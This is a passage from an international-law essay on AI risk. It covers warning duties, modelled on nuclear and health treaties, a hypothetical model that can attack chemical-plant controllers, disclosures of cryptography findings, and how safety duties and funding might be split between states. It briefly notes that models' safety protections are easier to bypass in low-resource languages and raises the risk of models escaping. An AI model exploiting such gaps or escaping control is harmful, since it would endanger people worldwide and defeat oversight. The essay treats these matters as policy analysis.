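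The judges saw no urgent danger and refused the request. But in paragraph 84 of their order they held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the plant's risks and devise ways to deal with them, and they ordered the countries to consult "forthwith". Britain began commissioning the plant with plutonium later that month.

A government worried about a foreign AI model could hope for a similar outcome, with talks and documents but no suspension. The tribunal could do even that much only because the law of the sea convention bound both countries and gave it the power to act.

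Outside environmental law, the best authority for a duty to warn is Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice based Albania's duty to warn ships about mines in its waters partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which do not depend on the type of damage. However, the danger was immediate and Albania knew about it. The case would therefore support a duty to warn about AI agents already loose on foreign networks much more readily than a duty to warn about an unreleased model.

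### Two treaties that make warnings compulsory

When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, fallout on a worker's shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months, and it entered into force that October. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined.

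The International Health Regulations took their present form in 2005, after China had been slow to report the SARS outbreak. They cover events that are hard to define in advance, so they include a test for deciding what to report. A health ministry asks whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether those countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO).

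| | Nuclear accidents (1986) | Health emergencies (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety | Any event that may become a public health emergency of international concern |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with details to follow "promptly" | 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify |
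| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The WHO, through a national office on call at all hours |
| Content | Time, place, likely cause, size of the release, weather and protective measures | Laboratory results, source of the risk, cases, deaths and control measures |
| Confidentiality | The notifying state may give details in confidence | The WHO generally withholds a notice from other governments until a set condition applies, such as confirmed international spread |
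| Compliance | No inspections; states may opt out of binding dispute settlement | The WHO may follow up press reports and ask for verification within 24 hours; no penalties |

States have not always complied with either treaty. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied any accident and no state has reported one. Russia could also have argued that the duty to notify never arose, because the levels in Europe were harmless.

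The WHO's power to act on unofficial reports proved useful at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its China office noticed a public statement from Wuhan about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked China for verification the next day. China answered on 3 January, which was late but probably sooner than if the WHO had not asked.

Reporting promptly can harm the country that reports. South Africa announced the omicron variant in November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it, and within days Britain, the United States and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that reported a dangerous AI model might similarly scare off the developer's investors and alert thieves to which company to steal from.

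The health regulations are the better model for what should trigger a warning about AI, because officials would have to judge a capability by several questions rather than a single measurement. The nuclear convention has two features worth copying. It expressly covers the activities of private companies under a state's jurisdiction, and it requires the warning to go directly to the countries in danger.

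Neither treaty solves the problem of detection. Sweden could measure Soviet fallout, and an epidemic eventually reaches a foreign hospital. A capability in an unreleased model leaves no trace outside the company, so other states would not know that a government had kept quiet. An AI treaty would need another way to expose concealed findings, such as legal protection for employees who report them.

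### The channels open in 2026

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members who serve as individuals, and the Assembly asked it for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other participants, scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its output is a summary written by the co-chairs.

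Neither body deals with military AI or receives confidential warnings. The panel may still matter in law, because its reports could eventually give courts the kind of agreed evidence on AI that they already have on climate change.

National AI safety institutes are closer to the technical work. Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. They have run joint tests, including one of whether AI agents would leak data or help with fraud and cyberattacks. In late 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

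The network does not require members to share their findings. But in 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release, so two governments can evidently test an unreleased model together when the developer agrees.

The only treaty duty written specifically for AI is in Article 25 of the Council of Europe's convention. Parties "shall, as appropriate," exchange information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks found in research. The convention mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use, but the drafters kept this duty outside the exemption, so it is one of the few international rules that cover unreleased models. The duty is weak because "as appropriate" lets each party decide what to send and when, and the convention's national security exception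 still applies. The United States has not ratified the convention, and China has not signed it.

The channel with the most potential is between the United States and China. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit, the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

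Rivals have made such arrangements binding before. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and so risk war. A channel is much less reliable when neither side has a duty to use it. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

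### A dangerous capability in an unreleased model

Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examines an American company's next model and finds that it can take over the controllers that run many chemical plants across forty countries. A German firm makes the controllers. The American company plans to release the model in six weeks.

Neither the nuclear convention nor the health regulations applies, since nothing has leaked and nobody is ill. The strongest existing rule is the customary duty to notify and consult, which is relevant because the danger is partly environmental and the release is a planned activity. The United States would owe notice to countries with such plants if it needed their help to choose the right precautions. It probably would need their help, since only they know which plants still run the vulnerable equipment.

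Customary international law sets no deadline for notice, though notice that arrived after a model's release would be useless. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, states must wait up to six months for a reply before they authorise a project. Few AI developers could stay in business if they had to wait six months to release every model, but a shorter pause for the rare dangerous model could be reasonable.

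The US government could avoid the duty by making the company fix the problem first. If safeguards reliably stopped the model from attacking controllers, the release would no longer create a significant risk. Some danger would remain, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

| Who needs to know | Today | Under an AI treaty based on the health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency services office | Required of the developer: a summary of its own assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | No change |
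| European Commission | Promised by developers that signed the EU code: a safety report by the time of release in Europe | No change, plus the notice that all parties receive |
| The German manufacturer | Encouraged: the flaws and possible remedies, with no deadline | Required: technical details as soon as officials confirm the finding |
| Countries that use the controllers | Required if their help is needed to choose precautions; before release, with no fixed date | Required within 24 hours of confirmation: the kind of harm, the equipment at risk and protective steps |
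| Other governments | Encouraged | Required later, through a secretariat |
| The public | Permitted | Permitted once a remedy exists |

Under the UN experts' 2015 norms on cyberspace, states "should" encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, including to the manufacturer, and share remedies. Since 2024, states have also kept a UN directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, which an AI treaty could use from the start.

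The answer would be different if Britain's institute had made the discovery. The model is not under British jurisdiction, so Britain would not owe other states notice of the release, and its agreement with the developer might oblige it to keep the result confidential. In the equivalent case, the health regulations require a state that learns of certain risks abroad, for example through cases that travellers bring in, to tell the WHO within 24 hours. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, because the government that finds a danger will often not be the one that can regulate it.

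After a declaration of common concern, a court might read "necessary" more broadly when deciding whether notice was required. But a declaration could not create a deadline or a secretariat. States would need a treaty for those.

### When governments prefer silence

International law already allows states to keep some secrets. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state may withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, but must cooperate in good faith and provide as much as the circumstances allow. Some treaties also require a state to give reasons for a refusal. In 2008 the International Court of Justice found that France was entitled to refuse Djibouti a judicial file that contained defence secrets, but had broken such a treaty by not explaining why it refused.

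Secrecy can harm foreigners. For years the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so it could use it for spying. The agency warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool it used to exploit the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used the stolen tool in WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of the hospital and other health service trusts in England.

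A request for commercial information has also failed. In a second case about Sellafield, Ireland asked for passages that Britain had removed from two consultants' reports on the economics of the plant. In 2003 a majority of the arbitrators held that Britain did not have to disclose them, because information such as sales figures was not environmental information under the north-east Atlantic treaty. A warning about AI seldom needs such figures, but a developer could claim that its test methods or training data were equally commercial.

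The most serious reason to withhold a warning is that the detail needed to prove a danger may also teach someone how to cause it. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, and officials tried to arrange for only scientists and health workers with a real need to receive them. They could not set up a system in time, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012. The Dutch government also made one team apply for an export licence before sending its paper to the journal. The case suggests that governments that want to share dangerous findings selectively should decide who qualifies before they have a finding to share.

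### The cryptography findings of 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

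*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the leading developers to go further and pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The companies' statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

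The public warning had come three days earlier, on 2 December. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to "post-quantum" encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA listed cryptographic methods to remove but did not disclose whether anyone had broken them.

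This was enough to make other governments react. Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that the European Commission shared the American concerns the day after the appeal, and that German cybersecurity authorities did not rule out shortening their own deadlines. They did not need the attack itself in order to act, because they had the remedy.

The timing is harder to defend. VandeHei writes that the developers and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. In their statement, the companies mention reports to the US government but to no other, though close allies may have heard something through intelligence channels. Replacing encryption takes years, so a delay of several months leaves other countries materially less protected. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

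A defender of the delay could reply that revealing even the existence of a weakness helps attackers, since mathematicians in Beijing or Moscow would learn that the search is worth the money. That is a good reason for a short delay while officials prepare advice, but it becomes weaker as the delay goes on, because rivals with capable models may find the same weakness anyway.

No existing rule clearly obliged the United States to tell anyone sooner. Rules on environmental damage do not cover broken encryption. The Corfu Channel case also fits badly, because the weakness is in mathematics that everyone uses, and only the knowledge of it was on American territory. The 2015 norm on sharing remedies did apply, and the American warning arguably followed it, though late. A treaty that set a deadline for warning others would have made the most difference.

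### Export controls on a warning

Even a government that wants to share may have laws that restrict what its companies can share. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps, and exempts technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

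A foreign institute could test a released Chinese model through an app. App access would help much less with an unreleased model, for which the institute might need the weights or a technical description. The Chinese developer might first have to get a licence to send either abroad, and that delay could easily make a warning come too late.

Chinese law already restricts some warnings more directly. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. That December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. The business had reported a severe flaw in widely used software to the American foundation that maintains it, but had not promptly told the ministry.

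These laws bind companies and researchers but do not prevent the state itself from sending a warning. China could therefore join a treaty under which governments warn each other, without repealing any of these laws. A standing exemption for safety notices would be sensible in both China and the United States, so that a developer could speak to a foreign institute directly in an emergency.

### Telling the right people the right amount

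The best answer to the conflict is graded disclosure, in which each recipient learns only what it needs to act. Governments with chemical plants need to know which controllers are at risk, the manufacturer needs the details of the flaw, and almost nobody needs the model's full output. This works well when there is a remedy to share, but badly for something like a recipe for a new pathogen, where even a vague notice may help a terrorist and the recipients can do little beyond watching for suspicious orders of laboratory materials.

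Graded disclosure is easier with an intermediary that both sides trust. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects private chemical companies worldwide, including in the United States and China. It classifies what it learns at several levels of secrecy, and companies can negotiate how much inspectors see. Governments and businesses accept the inspections because, without them, rivals might be hiding weapons.

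Cryptographers set up something similar for themselves in November 2026, when they formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group during online speculation about AI breakthroughs (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Its 21 members will advise researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026).

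The group's first case concerned different results, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic gave the results to several members on 16 November. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. It advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. This quick expert check calmed the public, and it compares well with the months of official silence about the other weaknesses.

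It was an easier case, however, because Anthropic intended to publish. A group of private experts has no power to make a company or a government hand over a finding, and an international secretariat that stored many such findings would be an obvious target for spies. It would be safer for the secretariat to hold only short notices and leave the technical details with the state that sent them. A treaty article on these lines might read:

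> A Party that finds that an AI system under its jurisdiction has a capability likely to cause severe harm in other states shall notify the secretariat within 24 hours of confirming the finding, and in any case within 14 days of first observing the capability. The notice shall describe the kind of harm, who or what is at risk, and any known protective measures. The Party may withhold methods, model weights and trade secrets, but shall give its reasons.

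Without the outer limit of 14 days, a government could avoid the duty by never confirming a finding. In the cryptography case, the article would have required the United States to send a short notice, without the mathematics, months before December. The NSA would certainly object that even this reveals too much, and the drafters might have to let a state delay a notice while it prepares a remedy. If so, they should limit the delay, because an open-ended national security exception would cover most of the findings other countries need to hear about.

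## Dividing duties between AI-leading states and the rest

A government can act on a warning about a dangerous AI model only if someone on its staff understands the warning. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Requiring every state to test models, staff a warning office and pay for safety research would burden Kenya far more than the United States, which hosts much more of the risk.

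Climate law deals with a similar inequality through the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share the duty to act, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its resources.

### From lists of countries to national circumstances

States adopted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration bases it on two grounds, contribution to the problem and capacity to act. It refers to states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation", and developed countries acknowledge in it a responsibility that comes partly from "the technologies and financial resources they command". The United States accepted only the second ground. It stated for the record that Principle 7 gave developed countries a leading role because of their wealth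 and expertise, and that it created no obligation or liability for the United States.

The climate convention of the same year applied the principle by listing which countries had which duties. Every party must report its emissions and run a national climate programme. The countries in Annex I, which are the industrialised countries and the former communist states of Europe, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions. Annex II, a shorter list without the former communist states, names the countries that must help developing countries with money and technology. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set numerical limits only for 37 states and the European Union.

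Lists are easy to apply but hard to revise. South Korea and Mexico joined the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, in the 1990s but stayed off Annex I of the UN climate convention. Singapore and Qatar also stayed off it, even though they became richer than most of the countries on it. The lists also weakened support for the convention's regime in Washington. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 that the United States should accept no new emissions limits unless developing countries took on specific commitments in the same period.

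The Paris Agreement does not sort countries into lists with different duties. Every party must prepare a climate plan and make it more demanding over time. The agreement keeps the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, but adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances", which the United States and China had agreed on in a joint announcement in November 2014. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on what countries of the global South could do about catastrophic AI risk, gives India much of the credit for keeping the principle in the agreement. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that the added words leave the core of the principle intact, but reflect that a state's status as developed or developing is "not static".

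The Paris wording is the better precedent for AI. A list of AI-leading states made in 2026 would go out of date much faster than the 1992 lists did, and the two states that matter most have agreed to the Paris wording before.

### Contribution, capacity and the status of the principle

For the richest and poorest countries, dividing duties by contribution or by capacity leads to the same result. According to figures the Court took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, developed countries produced 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent. For countries in between, the results can differ. A rich country with clean electricity has plenty of capacity but contributed little. A middle-income country with many coal plants may have contributed a lot and still have millions of poor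 people.

When states pay according to how much they contributed to a problem, the payment resembles compensation for damage and can imply guilt. Payment according to capacity is closer to a progressive tax and implies no guilt, which is presumably why the United States has preferred it.

Lawyers have long argued over whether the principle is customary law or binds states only through treaties. The Court took a position between the two, writing in paragraph 151 that the principle "does not establish new obligations" but helps courts to interpret treaties and to determine customary rules "relating to the environment". So a state cannot sue another simply for breaking the principle, but it can use the principle to argue that a rule already binding both requires more of the richer one.

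The words "relating to the environment" are a problem for AI, as they were for the duty to prevent harm. But a state's capacity matters even without those words, because due diligence varies with a state's means in any field. The Court cited its judgment on genocide in Bosnia, in which the diligence required of Serbia depended partly on its capacity to influence the people committing the crimes. A government that licenses a company's chips and buys its software has considerable influence over that company.

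Outside environmental law, neither contribution to the problem nor a duty to pay has comparable support. Developed countries owe climate finance because treaties provide that they "shall" supply it. The Paris Agreement doesn't specify an amount, yet the Court held that the support must be enough for the parties to achieve the agreement's aims. An AI treaty could also use "shall" without specifying an amount and still give poorer members grounds to argue for adequate support.

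### What the leading states would owe for AI

A state's contribution to AI risk, unlike its contribution to climate change, depends mostly on what its companies are developing now. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 is still warming the planet, but a chatbot from 2023 adds almost nothing to the danger in 2026. Historical responsibility, the main moral argument of developing countries in climate talks, is therefore a weak basis for dividing duties over AI. Published model weights are an exception, since nobody can recall them.

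On that measure the United States and China contribute by far the most to the risk. They also have the most capacity to reduce it, so both grounds assign them the heaviest duties. However, most of the expertise belongs to companies, so a government has that capacity only if it is willing to use its authority over them.

The leading states would have to do most of the restraint and testing, since the systems that need it are on their territory. They would also have to provide most of the money and share safety tools such as test sets and monitoring software. Customary international law arguably already requires some restraint and testing, at least where a model could cause environmental damage abroad. It only encourages states to fund other countries' safety work or share their tools, and a treaty would be needed to require either.

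AI differs from climate in what poorer countries give up by accepting strict rules. In 1992 they needed to burn more fuel to grow, so lighter limits on their emissions were fair. No country needs an uncontrollable AI model to grow, though it does need to be able to use safe ones. Differentiation is therefore a good argument for giving developing countries money and access to safe models, but a poor argument for giving them weaker safety rules.

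Access to safety tools can also help find weaknesses that tests in English miss. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports a finding by the UN's scientific panel that people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training text. A model that passes every test in English might still explain something dangerous to a person who asks in another language. Test sets written with native speakers would help find such gaps, and would benefit American developers as much as the speakers' own governments.

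### China on both sides of the line

China is an AI-leading state that describes itself as a developing country. It has never been listed in Annex I, and in 2024 its income per head was still just below the World Bank's high-income threshold.

China has begun to give up some of the privileges of developing-country status while still calling itself a developing country. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new special treatment in negotiations at the World Trade Organization. At the 2024 climate conference, China reported that it had provided and mobilised about 177 billion yuan (roughly $24 billion) for other developing countries since 2016. It treats this as voluntary help, however, and rejects any duty to pay.

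China's conduct on AI looks similar. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). That month, a UN-backed network of centres for building AI skills also opened in Geneva. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had led the preparations together with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries. At the opening, a Chinese ambassador called on states to supply the global South with more AI "public goods" (Fudan University, *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备*, 2026). China appears as a provider in both cases, but it has no obligation to provide any particular amount.

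A report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference goes further, proposing to divide responsibilities by development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation", and to make technologically leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. It cites the climate convention as a model. The report isn't government policy, but its contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, the kind of developers that would have to assess those risks.

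On these criteria, China would have to do about as much testing as the United States and perhaps contribute somewhat less money. The easiest way to achieve this is to base duties on what happens on a state's territory, for example by assigning them to "each Party in which companies develop the most capable AI systems". China could accept such wording without giving up the label it uses in trade and climate talks. The United States would probably insist on something similar, because the Senate seems very unlikely to approve an AI treaty that required less of China.

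The United Nations sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, which could help divide duties. Countries in the lowest tier, tier 0, have unreliable electricity and almost no experts, while those in the highest, tier 4, train their own large models. China clearly belongs in tier 4, whatever its income per head. The UN designed the tiers to direct aid and has not proposed using them to allocate duties. But countries can move between tiers, which was almost impossible with the annexes.

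### What developing states have asked for

Developing states have talked much more about what AI could do for them than about catastrophe. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, described AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for them in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It delivered the statement when the UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs' summary stresses that countries need the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as access to it (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*).

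The most concrete request is for computing power. The World Internet Conference quotes an estimate that, relative to income per head, AI chips can cost 10 to 30 times as much in African countries as in developed ones. In July, two networks of civil society groups from the global South asked for a shared public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the networks also explicitly asked for common but differentiated responsibilities in AI cooperation.

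Developing states also want a voice. The UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 of the 193 UN members had taken part in none of seven recent international AI governance initiatives. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) criticizes AI summits for sidelining many developing countries' priorities, but treats the February 2026 summit in New Delhi as an exception.

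A negotiator would have to offer states that do not lead in AI some help with capacity and access to win their votes for a declaration on catastrophic harm. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes pairing a global framework for evaluating frontier AI with one for capacity and access. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a comparable exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

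Spreading computing power at the scale anyone is proposing does not seriously risk spreading the ability to build dangerous systems. A few thousand chips at an African university would be very useful for medicine and farming, but far too few to train a frontier model.

### The Global Fund for AI and its fate

In September 2024, the UN advisory body recommended a Global Fund for AI to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments did not create the fund, but in the Global Digital Compact that month they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options". The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* marks this request as completed because the report on the options was delivered.

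The report, published in July 2025, suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Each country would get a minimum of computing power, data, skills and usable models, along with a national strategy. Governments and foundations would supply most of the money. Technology platforms might add 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. The precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, an international health agency. Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if it spent the same sum on AI.

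Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund at the New Delhi summit, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the fund existed or that any government had paid into it. Some of the cheaper recommendations, namely the scientific panel, the global dialogue and the network of training centres, do exist.

An African summit in 2025 also resolved to create a $60 billion regional fund, though the United Nations warns that several such announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. A joint initiative of the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementation in October 2026, starting with five countries (Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes a global hub for AI skills and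 technology transfer, modelled on the UN's climate technology centre.

All of these are meant to help countries use AI, which is a separate purpose from making frontier models safer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report by researchers at Oxford and several other institutions, is the best-known intellectual basis for the safety purpose. It sets out implications, challenges and research priorities, but does not seem to have led to a fund.

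Published safety research is a public good that every state can use, including those that did not pay for it, whereas a chip in Nairobi is not available in Dakar. Each state is therefore tempted to leave the cost of safety research to others, so a safety fund would need an agreed rule on who pays.

### Three ways to share a billion dollars

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and Kenya agreed to put $1 billion into a fund for AI safety research and testing. They could divide the cost in proportion to AI computing capacity, a rough measure of contribution to the risk, or to national income, which measures capacity to pay. They could also divide it in proportion to population, on the view that every person has an equal interest in safety.

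*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's computing power, China 15 per cent, the EU less than 5 per cent and everyone else 5 per cent. It uses data from the research group Epoch AI, whose count for May 2025 gave the same shares for the United States and China.

India's share has to be estimated. Its government's main programme had about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, so the programme would account for about 0.2 per cent. The calculation below assumes 1 per cent for India, to cover private data centres, the full 5 per cent for the EU, and close to zero for Kenya.

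The other inputs are World Bank figures for 2024. The United States had a gross domestic product of about $29.2 trillion and a population of about 340 million. The figures were about $19.4 trillion and 450 million for the EU, $18.7 trillion and 1,409 million for China, $3.9 trillion and 1,451 million for India, and $0.12 trillion and 56 million for Kenya. Each party's bill is $1 billion multiplied by its share of the five parties' total.

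| Bill in millions of dollars | By computing capacity | By national income | By population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 781 | 409 | 92 |
| China | 156 | 262 | 380 |
| European Union | 52 | 272 | 121 |
| India | 10 | 55 | 392 |
| Kenya | under 1 | 2 | 15 |

Dividing the cost by computing capacity instead of population multiplies the American bill by more than eight and divides India's by almost forty. India's 1 per cent share of the world's computing capacity is a guess, but it hardly affects the other countries' bills. If the share were 3 per cent, the American bill would fall only from $781 million to $765 million.

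Population is the hardest cost-sharing key to defend. Every country would pay the same 27 cents per person, but relative to national income, Kenya would pay almost forty times as much as the United States, even though Kenya does almost nothing to create the risk.

Dividing contributions by computing capacity would suit everyone except the United States. China, the EU, India and Kenya would each pay less under this key than under either of the others, so they could easily form a majority for it, but the United States could refuse to join. American negotiators would also have good grounds to object, because much of the computing runs ordinary services such as search and advertising, which create little frontier risk, and an efficient developer can build a dangerous model with fewer chips.

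The measure itself is also open to dispute. The figures above mostly count chips where they are located, but states could count them by owner. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is abroad. China's share is around 11 per cent when measured by the electrical power of the chips its companies own (Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*). That change alone would cut China's bill from $156 million to about $120 million. Governments might also start to under-report their data centres if each one raised their bill.

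Averaging computing capacity and national income would reflect both grounds of the principle. The United States would then pay $595 million, China $209 million, the EU $162 million, India about $33 million and Kenya about $1 million. An American government would still find a share of about 60 per cent hard to accept. No state pays more than 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, which is based on capacity to pay. China pays about 20 per cent of that budget despite its developing status.

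### Would lighter duties create havens?

The main objection to differentiated duties is that AI developers could move to wherever the rules are weakest. The World Internet Conference calls this the "barrel effect". A barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave, and a regulatory gap in one country could similarly endanger every country. Climate law tolerates some gaps because each tonne of carbon dioxide from a lightly regulated country adds only slightly to the total harm, whereas a single escaped AI model could do enormous harm wherever it came from.

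Poor countries are unlikely havens for training frontier models, because training takes huge amounts of capital, electricity and chips. Rich countries with light rules are much more plausible. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI and several partners announced a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The country has never been on Annex I of the climate convention, so an AI treaty that copied the convention's 1992 lists would give it the lighter duties of a developing country.

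Existing law leaves a smaller loophole. The International Court of Justice accepted that a state may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm if it lacked the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it, so a developer could in theory look for a host government too weak to be blamed. The Court added that a lack of means cannot justify "a general exemption" from due diligence. The developer's home state would also normally keep some authority over the company. But neither limit specifies what the host must check before the work begins.

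One reasonable approach is to let money and deadlines differ between states but keep minimum safety standards the same. The seabed chamber reasoned this way in its 2011 advisory opinion. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about ten thousand people, wanted to sponsor a mining company and had asked what its obligations would be. The chamber advised that a sponsoring state's general responsibilities were the same for developed and developing countries. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies from rich countries would set up in poor ones to escape regulation, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. The chamber added that developing states should receive help, including training.

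Deadlines can differ between countries, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, which let developing countries delay the phase-out of ozone-destroying gases by ten years. From 1990, a fund also covered their extra costs. But a country qualified for the delay only while it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main gases per person per year, which excluded developing countries whose own contribution had become significant.

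For AI, longer deadlines would suit duties such as setting up a national testing institute or an office for incident warnings. They would not suit the safety standards for frontier systems, because a ten-year delay would be longer than the whole history of such systems so far. A state with no frontier development would have nothing to regulate, so the standards would cost it very little until a developer arrived. A treaty article could read:

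> No Party shall allow anyone within its jurisdiction to train, test or release an AI system above the threshold in the annex unless the system meets the common safety standards. A Party that cannot check this itself shall have the secretariat check it before the work begins. Parties whose companies develop such systems shall bear the cost.

India might well object, because American companies became rich before any such standards existed, while an Indian developer that reached the frontier in 2028 would have to meet them from its first day. This grievance is fair, and it is the closest parallel in AI to the argument over historical emissions. The leading states could answer it by paying for the newcomer's testing and by giving India a real part in writing the standards. Exempting the developer would be the wrong remedy, since Indians would be among the people most exposed if its model escaped.

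The article would also bind only the states that joined. Shipping law has a partial remedy. Parties to the main treaty on pollution from ships must also apply its rules to visiting ships from non-member states, so those ships gain no advantage in port. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise refuse to admit models from a haven to their markets. This would not reach models that companies used only internally, but training those models still requires chips, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If the states that control the chip supply made meeting the common standards a condition of each large sale, a haven would find it difficult to get started.

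## What climate law achieved after climate change was declared a common concern

Nearly everything in the case for treating AI risk as a common concern comes from climate law, including the phrase itself, the 2025 opinion and the division of duties between rich and poor states. Advocates will eventually face the objection that climate law has failed, since global emissions are about 50% higher than around the time the General Assembly adopted resolution 43/53. The figures are bad, and advocates shouldn't try to explain them away, but the law's effect on emissions is much harder to determine than the rise itself.

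### Emissions, pledges and withdrawals

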